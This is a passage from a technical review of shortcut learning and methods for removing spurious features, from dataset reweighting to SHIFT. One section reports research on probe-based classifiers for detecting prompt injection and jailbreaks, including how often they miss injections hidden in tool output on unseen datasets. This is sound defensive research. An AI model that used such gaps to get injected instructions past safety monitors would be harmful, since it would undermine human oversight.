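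bit-ml, which developed BEE, advises analysts to insert the top concepts into inputs and count how many predictions change. Păduraru and colleagues did this for "firemen" with 1,000 generated images per prompt. The classifier recognised a peafowl in every picture of a peafowl alone, but in only 5.3% of pictures of a peafowl with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although none contained one. The test didn't include a control, such as a peafowl with a group of gardeners, but general confusion would be unlikely to produce the same wrong label so consistently.

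The evidence is weaker for another pair. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the predictions were the expected "American lobster". Most of the errors were predictions of other classes, so a control object would have been more useful here.

In notes from chest examinations, BEE flagged "chest examination" as a sign that the patient had no abnormal finding. When the phrase was added to every note, the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught fell by 2.2%. The weights revealed a real dependence, but the edited notes were needed to show that it was small.

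## Down-weighting, removing or keeping flagged features

Once an analyst has confirmed that a model relies on a spurious feature, there are five main ways to respond.

| Response | Suits cases where | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Down-weight examples | Some examples break the association | A few examples end up with most of the weight |
| Drop examples | A small part of the data causes the shortcut | The dropped examples may also teach the core feature |
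| Remove the feature | It carries no real information about the label | The model switches to a related cue |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The network has already learned the core feature | Someone has to identify the groups to balance |
| Keep the feature | Its association will hold in use, or the model can adapt to each context | The association changes and nobody notices |

The first four can all do harm if the flagged feature is really a core feature.

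### Balancing "not" by weighting examples

A weight multiplies an example's contribution to the training error. In source A of the NLI example, "not" occurs in 20 entailment, 40 neutral and 240 contradiction examples. For the labels to contribute equally, each should account for 100 of the 300, so each example's weight is 100 divided by the count for its label. This gives weights of 5 for entailment, 2.5 for neutral and 0.417 for contradiction.

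The contradiction share falls from 0.80 to 0.33, but a few examples now carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of the same precision:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 300² / (20 × 5² + 40 × 2.5² + 240 × 0.417²) = 90,000/792 ≈ 114

The 300 examples therefore carry about as much information as 114 equally weighted ones, and one mislabeled entailment example does as much damage as 12 mislabeled contradictions. Randomly dropping examples until each label had 20 would also balance the labels, but it would leave only 60 examples.

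The examples without "not" also need weights. There are 980, 960 and 760 of them across the three classes, so a model could still learn that a missing "not" makes contradiction less likely. Weights of 0.92, 0.94 and 1.18 correct this and only reduce the effective sample size from 2,700 to 2,664.

An even split may be too strict for a word with some real relevance to contradiction. In source B, 38% of the examples with "not" are contradictions. Weights of 4.5, 2.375 and 0.479 would give source A the same label shares as source B, with an effective sample size of 131.

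Balancing the matching paraphrase in the same way would cut its entailment share from 0.80 to 0.33 and teach the model that restating the premise is no evidence of entailment. The model would then lack a cue that is right 78% of the time in source B. An analyst who sets weights from a cross-class ranking could easily make this mistake, because the paraphrase ties with "not" in that ranking.

### Less-Learn-Shortcut

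In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) turn a word ranking directly into weights. They developed the method on LCQMC, a set of 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing. The method has four steps.

1. Find the biased words. A word's biased degree is the largest share of its examples that have any one label. A word counts as biased if it occurs at least three times and has a degree of at least 0.8. In LCQMC, 27% of the words are biased, and 41% of the pairs contain at least one.
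2. Adjust for frequency. The word's score is *b*_w = max *P*(*y* | *w*) + α*f*_w, where *f*_w is its count and α sets how much frequency matters.
3. Score the examples. An example's score *b* is the average score of its biased words. If a word points to one label and the word overlap between the questions points to the other, the method uses the lowest word score instead.
4. Set the loss weight, which is 1 − β(*b* − *b*_min)/(*b*_max − *b*_min). The highest-scoring example gets a weight of 1 − β and the lowest-scoring one gets 1. Examples without biased words also get 1.

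Source A shows why a word's frequency matters. "Not" has a biased degree of 0.8, while "zebra", which appears in three examples, has a biased degree of 1. If these were the only biased words and α were 0, the examples with "not" would keep their full weight and those with "zebra" would get the lowest weight. With α = 0.001, "not" scores 1.1 and "zebra" scores 1.003, so the order reverses. In the experiments, the frequency term helped BERT and ERNIE (a language model from Baidu) on adversarial tests but made RoBERTa slightly worse.

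The threshold also admits many chance associations. In LCQMC, 58% of the pairs share one label, so a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs three times has a 27% chance of counting as biased.

These weights depend only on the words, whereas those in the previous example also depend on the label. All 300 examples with "not" would get the same weight, apart from differences due to other biased words, so the contradiction share would stay near 0.80. The model learns less from all of these examples, including the 60 that contradict the shortcut.

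The table gives accuracy in percent. DuQM and HANS are adversarial tests, and the other two are ordinary held-out tests. The last two columns are for models trained on SNLI.

| Model | Training | LCQMC | DuQM | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 87.2 | 68.0 | 90.8 | 57.7 |
| BERT | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 87.9 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |
| ERNIE | Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.1 | 91.2 | 62.6 |
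| ERNIE | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.2 | 71.7 | 91.1 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.6 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 74.3 |
| RoBERTa | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.5 | 74.2 | 92.4 | 74.9 |

The gains on the adversarial tests are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but scores on the ordinary tests barely fall. For BERT and ERNIE, a second round of training on examples the model had learned and then forgotten worked better on HANS, reaching 61.5% and 65.2%. When BERT was trained on MNLI, where only 202 words counted as biased, Less-Learn-Shortcut raised its HANS score by just 0.2 points. HANS tests reliance on word overlap, so weights based on single words may not help much there.

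### Whether balanced data gives an unbiased model

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words across labels at once, then checked whether the trained models still associated those words with particular labels. They used an optimiser to choose a weight for each training example that would bring every common word's label shares as close to even as possible. In SNLI, this covered 3,866 words that each occurred at least 100 times.

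The table shows the average gap between the label shares for a feature and the shares expected if the feature and label were not associated. QQP is a set of question pairs from Quora, labeled as duplicates or not. The last two columns show the gap for 200 randomly chosen word pairs, which the optimiser ignored.

| Dataset | Words: before | Words: after | Word pairs: before | Word pairs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
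| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

The weighting succeeded for single words in three datasets but made MNLI worse, perhaps because its words were already nearly balanced. Serrano and colleagues therefore trained models only on the other three.

To test the models, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They divided the test examples containing these words into "usual" ones, where the label matches the word's association, and "unusual" ones, where it doesn't. An example could be in both sets if it contained several of the words. A model that ignores the associations should be about equally accurate on both sets.

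A permutation test measures how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be by chance. Suppose a word occurs in 80 usual and 20 unusual examples, and the model makes four errors on the usual examples and six on the unusual ones. If the ten errors were scattered at random across all 100 examples, the probability of four or fewer falling among the usual ones would be about 0.004.

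The next table gives the p-values. For RoBERTa-large, it shows the highest p-value from three runs, which is the weakest evidence of bias among them. The LSTMs, an older kind of network, were trained from scratch, so they could not have learned the associations from pretraining.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, reweighted | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
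| QNLI | 0.05 | 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Reweighting usually weakened the evidence of bias, but it remained very strong in every case except RoBERTa on QNLI, where there was little to begin with. For the LSTM on QQP, the evidence became stronger, although the paper reports that the p-values rose throughout.

Serrano and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that unusual examples may be of lower quality. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely show whether something is a person's favourite, so a hypothesis containing "favorite" should usually be neutral. Examples with another label may be odd or wrong, and reweighting gives them more influence.

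The unusual examples may also be too few to learn from. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance the labels, those 13 would need an average weight of about 122, and the effective sample size would be at most 29. The extra weight would not give the model any new examples. A large network may also memorise the 13, after which their error is close to zero and multiplying it by 122 changes little.

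The third explanation is that weighting single words can create associations for word pairs. Suppose the phrase "not alone" occurs in ten entailment and ten contradiction examples in source A. With the weights of 5 and 0.417, it counts as 50 entailment examples and about 4 contradiction examples, so the correction for "not" has turned a neutral phrase into a strong cue for entailment.

They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove such biases. The experiments support this for weights based on single words but don't show how much bias remained. A p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as the size of the difference. A model could also do worse on unusual examples without relying on the word, if those examples are harder or more often mislabeled.

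### Masking influential words

If weighting the data isn't enough, another option is to penalise the model's dependence on particular words. *DBR* (divergence-based regularisation; Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary BERT model and use integrated gradients to find the three words or word pieces in each example that contribute most to the correct label.
2. Train a small model that receives only those three words. If it predicts one label with high confidence, the example probably contains a shortcut.
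3. Turn this confidence into a probability of masking, using the variance of the small model's label probabilities. For three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.24, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.003. The method rescales the variances to run from 0 to 1 within each training batch.
4. Train a new BERT model on the original examples, with a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions for the original and masked versions.

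Masking at random, which the paper calls soft masking, is meant to limit the damage when an influential word is a core feature, such as "excellent" in a film review. Always masking the three words gave lower accuracy on all eight test sets.

The next table compares results from soft masking and ordinary training, in percent. The FEVER symmetric set is a fact-checking test with the usual word cues removed, and PAWS contains question pairs with high word overlap.

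| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric (v2) | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Soft masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

These gains are larger than those of Less-Learn-Shortcut, with a similarly small loss of accuracy on ordinary data. However, ordinary BERT trained on MNLI scored 62.4% on HANS here, but 52.0% for Du and colleagues and 52.4% for Ravuru and Srivastava. These differences are larger than the 6-point gain, so comparing results across papers is unreliable. The paper also states that its method beat all the others on HANS, but its own results show another method scoring higher, at 68.7%. On PAWS, the method's accuracy of 41.8% is still below half on a task with two labels. An older weighting method reached 57.4%, although its accuracy on QQP fell to 85.2%.

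The small model classified 97% of a sample of MNLI training pairs correctly from three words each. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model measures shortcuts well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They chose the words by their contribution to the correct label, so the choice itself can reveal the answer.

Removing a feature is simpler when it has no legitimate use, like a network address that only identifies where someone recorded the traffic. The word "not" does have a legitimate use, and deleting it everywhere would leave many sentences with the wrong meaning. Removal can also happen inside the network, as when EvA erases connections class by class. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, 2025) reports that a fully trained network contains a smaller subnetwork that uses only invariant features. That makes removal look promising, but the skin-cancer network in an earlier section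 lost some accuracy on malignant images when pruning removed its reliance on the coloured patch.

### SART and the evidence from gradients

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) presents SART, a method that looks for shortcuts in each training example's gradient, which determines how the example would change the model's parameters. SART compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of a trusted validation set. It also measures the share *R* of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it.

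If *A* is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, the score and the resulting weight are

*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5), *w* = exp(−3*S*)

For example, a training example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a weight of 0.17. One with *A* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.4 keeps its full weight.

SART then alters the gradients, a step the paper calls gradient surgery. If *A* is below 0.3, SART removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. When *A* is negative, this stops the example from worsening validation performance. But when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part that would have improved validation performance. When *R* is high, SART also shrinks the part of the gradient that comes from the answer.

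The next table gives averages over three synthetic tasks. In one, the model has to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether *a* is at least 5. Perturbed accuracy is the accuracy on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Data filtering removes examples that the model classifies with high confidence, and influence filtering removes those estimated to harm its predictions. F1 measures how well a method detects the shortcut examples.

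| Method | Accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 19.4 | – |
| Data filtering | 74.7 | 54.6 | 0.69 |
| Influence filtering | 76.0 | 47.7 | – |
| SART, weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 | 0.85 |
| SART, gradient surgery only | 73.5 | 40.5 | 0.82 |
| SART, both | 92.5 | 87.9 | 0.64 |

The full version of SART detected shortcuts less well than plain filtering, but its accuracy was 17.8 points higher. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the correction after detection, because filtering discards examples while SART keeps their useful part. This explanation only loosely fits the results for the partial versions of SART, which detected shortcuts much better than the full version but were less accurate.

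The validation set may explain more of the gain. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% follow the shortcut rule, while all 500 validation examples follow the true rule. Unlike ordinary training, SART uses the gradients of those 500 examples during training. A fairer comparison would add the validation examples to the ordinary training data, but none of the 11 baselines does this.

If the shortcut rule also set the labels of those training examples, many of the labels are wrong. Training only on that data would then favor the shortcut, because the shortcut would match most labels wherever the two rules conflict. Ordinary training's 3.2% perturbed accuracy on the addition task is consistent with this explanation. The problem would be closer to correcting bad labels than to ignoring a spurious feature in correctly labeled data.

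Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes "accuracy" as accuracy on cases where the shortcut and the true rule give the same answer. A model that used the shortcut should score close to 100% on these cases, but the model trained ordinarily scored 68.8%. The settings that produced the main result (92.5% and 87.9%) gave only 87.6% and 74.2% in the paper's comparison of 80 configurations.

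The model is also small, with four layers and about 3.2 million parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base. These results are therefore weak evidence that SART would help the large language models the paper discusses.

### Dropping a few examples

Dropping examples prevents a network from memorising them, which it can do regardless of their weights. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) studies cues that are too rare for most methods to detect. In one test, a model classifies people in CelebA photographs as men or women, after training on data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wear glasses. This lowered accuracy on women with glasses considerably. Methods that infer a cue from how quickly a network learns each example couldn't identify the men with glasses, even when 50% of the men wore them.

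They then tested which examples teach the network a cue. First, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured each example's difficulty early in training by

‖*p* − *y*‖₂

where *p* contains the predicted probabilities and *y* has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, a correct prediction at 90% confidence gives 0.14, and a wrong one at 80% gives 1.13.

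They drew a line through the centre of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of one class. At test time, they added the line to images of another class. The line caused few errors in networks trained with it on the easiest images, but many in those trained with it on the hardest. A plausible reason is that the core feature already removes most of the error on an easy image, so the network gains little from learning the line.

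Their method therefore removes a small subset of the training data that should contain these difficult examples, without anyone having to identify the cue first. In the university's announcement, Shipman (2025) reports that removing the data had no significant adverse effects. Mulchandani and Kim also report state-of-the-art results on more familiar tests, including Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

Difficulty scores can flag the wrong examples for removal when the spurious feature is common. A network that relies on the background will have difficulty classifying a waterbird on land, so dropping the hardest examples could remove those that contradict the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* shows that the difficulty score of a Waterbirds image can change greatly when the background is removed during training.

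That paper instead measures how difficult each example's spurious and core features are to learn. It first trains a biased model, giving each example a weight of exp(−loss/median loss) after every pass over the data. An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, while one with three times the median loss gets 0.05, so this model concentrates on the easy cue. A second model then trains with the logarithm of the first model's probabilities added to its output, so its loss falls more when it learns what the first model missed. An example's accumulated loss in the first model estimates the difficulty of its spurious features, and its accumulated loss in the second estimates the difficulty of its core features. Ordinary training on 10% of the Waterbirds data, chosen with these scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than ordinary training without the selection.

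However, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing methods for pruning training data to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers. The timing of removal also matters. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks were trained for 70 epochs (passes over the data) with a rare spurious pattern, then for another 70 without the affected examples. On all three datasets, they still relied on the pattern about as much as before. An analyst who drops examples should therefore retrain from the beginning.

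### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. So deep feature reweighting (DFR; Kirichenko et al., 2023) retrains only the final layer, using data balanced across the groups, to change how that layer combines the units.

Suppose one hidden unit identifies the type of bird correctly 90% of the time, and another identifies the background, which matches the label 95% of the time in training. If their errors are independent given the label, the best final layer weights each unit by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background. When the first unit correctly identifies a waterbird on land, the image scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the network predicts "landbird". In balanced data, the background matches the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5)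 = 0. The same image then scores 2.2, and the network correctly predicts "waterbird".

Retraining only the final layer takes little compute, and the layer has few enough parameters to train on a small balanced set. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) cites several studies in which this method did better than more elaborate ones on standard tests of spurious correlations. The large gains on bird and skin images described earlier also support this approach.

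The main difficulty is getting the balanced set. Mulchandani and Kim consider it unrealistic to expect group labels for every example, although rules like UNMASK's can sometimes supply them. Retraining also can't recover a core feature that the network never represented, as may have happened with the photographs in the MNIST-CIFAR experiment.

### Keeping an unstable feature and adapting to it

An unstable feature can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense, because changing the tide wouldn't change the light. But both depend on the moon, and the relationship is probably stable enough for prediction. If a model will only be used in one setting where an association is known to hold, removing the feature may just make the model less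 accurate.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* keeps even features whose association with the label changes between contexts. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses several training contexts to learn which features are stable. In a new context without labels, it uses predictions from the stable features to learn how the unstable ones relate to the label there.

For example, suppose a set of coloured digits has two equally common labels, and a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every context. In the new context, only 10% of the red digits have label 1, but the model does not have this information.

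1. The model uses shape to give each digit a provisional label. If the shape suggests label 1, it assigns 1 with probability 0.75, and otherwise with probability 0.25. These provisional labels are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time for each label.
2. It finds how often red digits get the provisional label 1. This will be 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 40% of the time.
3. It corrects for the errors in the provisional labels. If ε₀ and ε₁ are their accuracies for labels 0 and 1, the true share is

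   *P*(*Y* = 1 | red) = (0.40 + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.025/0.25 = 0.10

4. It combines the two cues by multiplying their odds, which is enough when the labels are equally common. A red digit whose shape suggests label 1 has odds of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the probability of label 1 is 0.25.

The model can therefore be right 90% of the time in the new context, although predictions from shape alone are right only 75% of the time. It can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without new labels if the shape-based probabilities are accurate.

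The proof requires shape and colour to be independent once the label is known. If the supposedly stable predictor still used colour, its provisional labels would follow colour too, and the correction would wrongly count this as evidence about the true labels. Weak stable features also need more data, because dividing by 0.25 in step 3 turns a sampling error of 0.02 in the 40% into an error of 0.08.

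The table gives test accuracy in percent. The independence condition holds in the first synthetic test but not the second. PACS contains pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles, and each PACS test leaves one style out of training.

| Method | Synthetic, independent | Synthetic, dependent | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9 | 11.6 | 93.0 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
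| IRM | 74.9 | 69.6 | 93.3 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adapting | 74.7 | 74.9 | 93.7 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adapting | 89.2 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 |

Adapting added about 14 points in both synthetic tests, even though one of them violated the independence condition. The paper suggests that the violation may have been weak in the test context or that a looser condition may be enough. Adapting added 2 to 3 points on PACS. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

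This approach needs a reliable stable predictor and plenty of unlabeled examples from each new context. Someone still has to decide which features are stable before the model can safely use the others.

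## How the methods perform on language models

Large language models change the search for shortcuts in three ways. A pretrained model has already learned something about most tasks, which affects how much it relies on a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. People often prompt the model instead of training it, so there may be no labeled dataset in which to count features. The candidate features include directions in the model's activations as well as words in the text, and a sparse autoencoder can supply tens of thousands of these directions.

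Tests up to 2024 found that larger language models were not reliably more robust to shortcuts than smaller ones, and results since then are mixed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. The test covered 124 spurious patterns, and even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns that were new to them, but it lowered their overall performance.

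### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Language models that act as agents read emails, web pages and other text from strangers, which may contain instructions meant to hijack them, an attack called prompt injection. Developers train classifiers to detect prompt injection, harmful requests and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, February 2026) tests whether such classifiers work on datasets they were not trained on.

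The classifier is a linear probe that applies logistic regression to a language model's activations at the end of the prompt. The main model is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the data are about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Many of the datasets have only one label. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, while a collection of emails from the company Enron is entirely benign. A cue that identifies the Enron emails, such as their layout, therefore predicts "benign" whatever the emails say. The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A second classifier, using sparse autoencoder features, correctly identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

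Ordinary cross-validation puts examples from every dataset in both the training and the test data. Fomin instead trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset, counting two datasets with the same task as one. The table gives the AUROC for telling malicious prompts from benign ones.

| Model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
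| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | 0.910 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The 4B Qwen did slightly better than the 2B one, but the 70B Llama did no better than the 8B one. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on the 70B model caught 29% or 65% of them, depending on the layer, while the probe on the 8B model caught 99%.

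For six datasets, Fomin compares accuracy on an official test split with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The largest loss was on jayavibhav, a set of jailbreaks and injections, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels still lost an average of 12.5 points relative to cross-validation, so single-label datasets don't account for all of the loss. Some of it comes from the cutoff. The probe flags a prompt if its score is above 0.5, but the best cutoff for an unseen dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

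To find the features responsible, Fomin trains the classifier on sparse autoencoder features and calculates how much of each feature's coefficient survives:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of feature *j* with all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset *i*. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without the Enron emails and 0.1 without jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05. A retention below 0.5 marks the feature as a dataset shortcut, and a negative retention means the coefficient changed sign. Retention measures cross-context variation using the classifier's coefficients instead of the label shares.

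Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Fomin also divides how often each feature fires on malicious prompts by how often it fires on benign ones. This ratio measures variation across classes. The next table compares the two measures for Llama-3.1-8B.

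| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (low retention) | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

Six of the 29 features that fired much more often on malicious prompts were therefore unstable. One of them kept only 3% of its coefficient when jayavibhav was excluded. Someone who looked only at the firing ratio would have trusted all six. The exact count means little because it depends on the cutoff, falling from 11 at 1.0 to 1 at 2.0.

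Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only InjecAgent contained injections in tool output, a feature that detected them correctly would lose most of its coefficient when that dataset was left out. A spurious feature can also have high retention. If several benign datasets consisted of emails, a feature for email layout could keep its coefficient whichever dataset was left out.

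Removing the flagged features barely helped. For Llama-3.1-8B, setting all 14 to zero changed the average AUROC on unseen datasets with mixed labels from 0.867 to 0.866. For Gemma-3-27B, setting the 22 shortcuts to zero raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Six other remedies on the Llama model, including several ways of reweighting the examples, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.4 points. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of injections but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the signals that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks.

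Fomin uses retention to down-weight features only when explaining individual predictions, multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, *r*ⱼ. This changed the 20 most important features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The features that moved up had much higher retention than those that moved down, but multiplying by retention makes that almost inevitable. There is no evidence yet that people find the new explanations more useful.

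Prompting a model to judge the text avoids the training data, but the result depends on the prompt's wording. With four prompts, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of injections hidden in material such as emails. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts. A prompt with three worked examples caught 46% at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same false-alarm rate on datasets not used to train it.

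### When two features predict the label equally well

Comparing datasets can't help if two features occur together in all of them. In 2026, researchers used Qwen3-1.7B to test which feature a classifier learns in that case. For example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted the new passages by language, not by whether they contained code.

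The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs from 37 features, pairing the features in both possible ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on the model's activations.

In both cases, giving each feature a single number, its strength, was enough to predict most of the results. The difference between two strengths estimates the average log-odds that the classifier follows the stronger feature on the swapped passages. For example, strengths of 9 for language and 4 for code would give log-odds of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of language. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which feature would win in a new pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probing.

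For probes, there is a simple reason for this. Suppose the first feature shifts the average activation by the vector *a* or −*a*, and the second by *b* or −*b*. The two training classes then lie at *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, so the probe points roughly along *a* + *b*. A swapped passage lies at *a* − *b*, and its score is

(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) = ‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖²

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature changes the activations more, which resembles the role of availability in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. The results of fine-tuning were harder to predict from the activations, and they ranked the features in an order that agreed only moderately with the probes' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.63).

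Language and leetspeak (text with digits in place of some letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. So a classifier trained to detect lies could easily learn some other difference between the true and false examples.

When the prompt named the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually shifted towards it. The probe hardly changed, although the same instruction came before the passage in the model's input. Scaling up to Qwen3.6-27B made all the safety-related features stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, and instructions then worked well even for lying, but the larger size helped less with probes.

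Examples that break the correlation also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. Adding one of the two swapped groups to the training data, labeled by the weaker feature, corrected the predictions on the other group for 69% of pairs. This usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

The passages are synthetic, and real shortcuts rarely match the label perfectly. AI agents wrote and ran much of the code. The researcher in charge estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is correct, but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

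### SHIFT: asking people which features are relevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) relies on a person to decide which feature is core when two predict the label equally well. Its method, SHIFT, finds the features a trained classifier uses internally and removes those the person considers irrelevant.

They tested it on short biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifiers were linear layers on top of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

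1. Find the features that matter. Sparse autoencoders split the activations throughout the model into features. For each feature, the method estimates how much the classifier's error would rise if the feature were zero. The simplest estimate is −*a* · ∂*m*/∂*a*, where *a* is the feature's activation and *m* is the error. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3, the error would rise by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues average the derivative over ten values of the activation for a better estimate.
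2. Inspect them. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. This left 55 of 67 features for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma marked as irrelevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the final layer on the same biased data.

The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

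| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Removing single units | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
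| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT used only biased data, but with retraining it performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Deep feature reweighting would need balanced examples for the retraining, but SHIFT could use biased ones because it had already removed most of the information about gender.

Removing single units worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the units. The units that carried the most information about gender also helped to identify the profession. Removing the same number of random autoencoder features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most random features are rarely active. A better control would remove random features that the classifier used.

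Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the shortcut in advance, but in this test they had built the shortcut into the data themselves, which makes features for gender easier to recognise. It would also be harder to decide whether to remove a feature such as negation in NLI, which is partly relevant to the label.

### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

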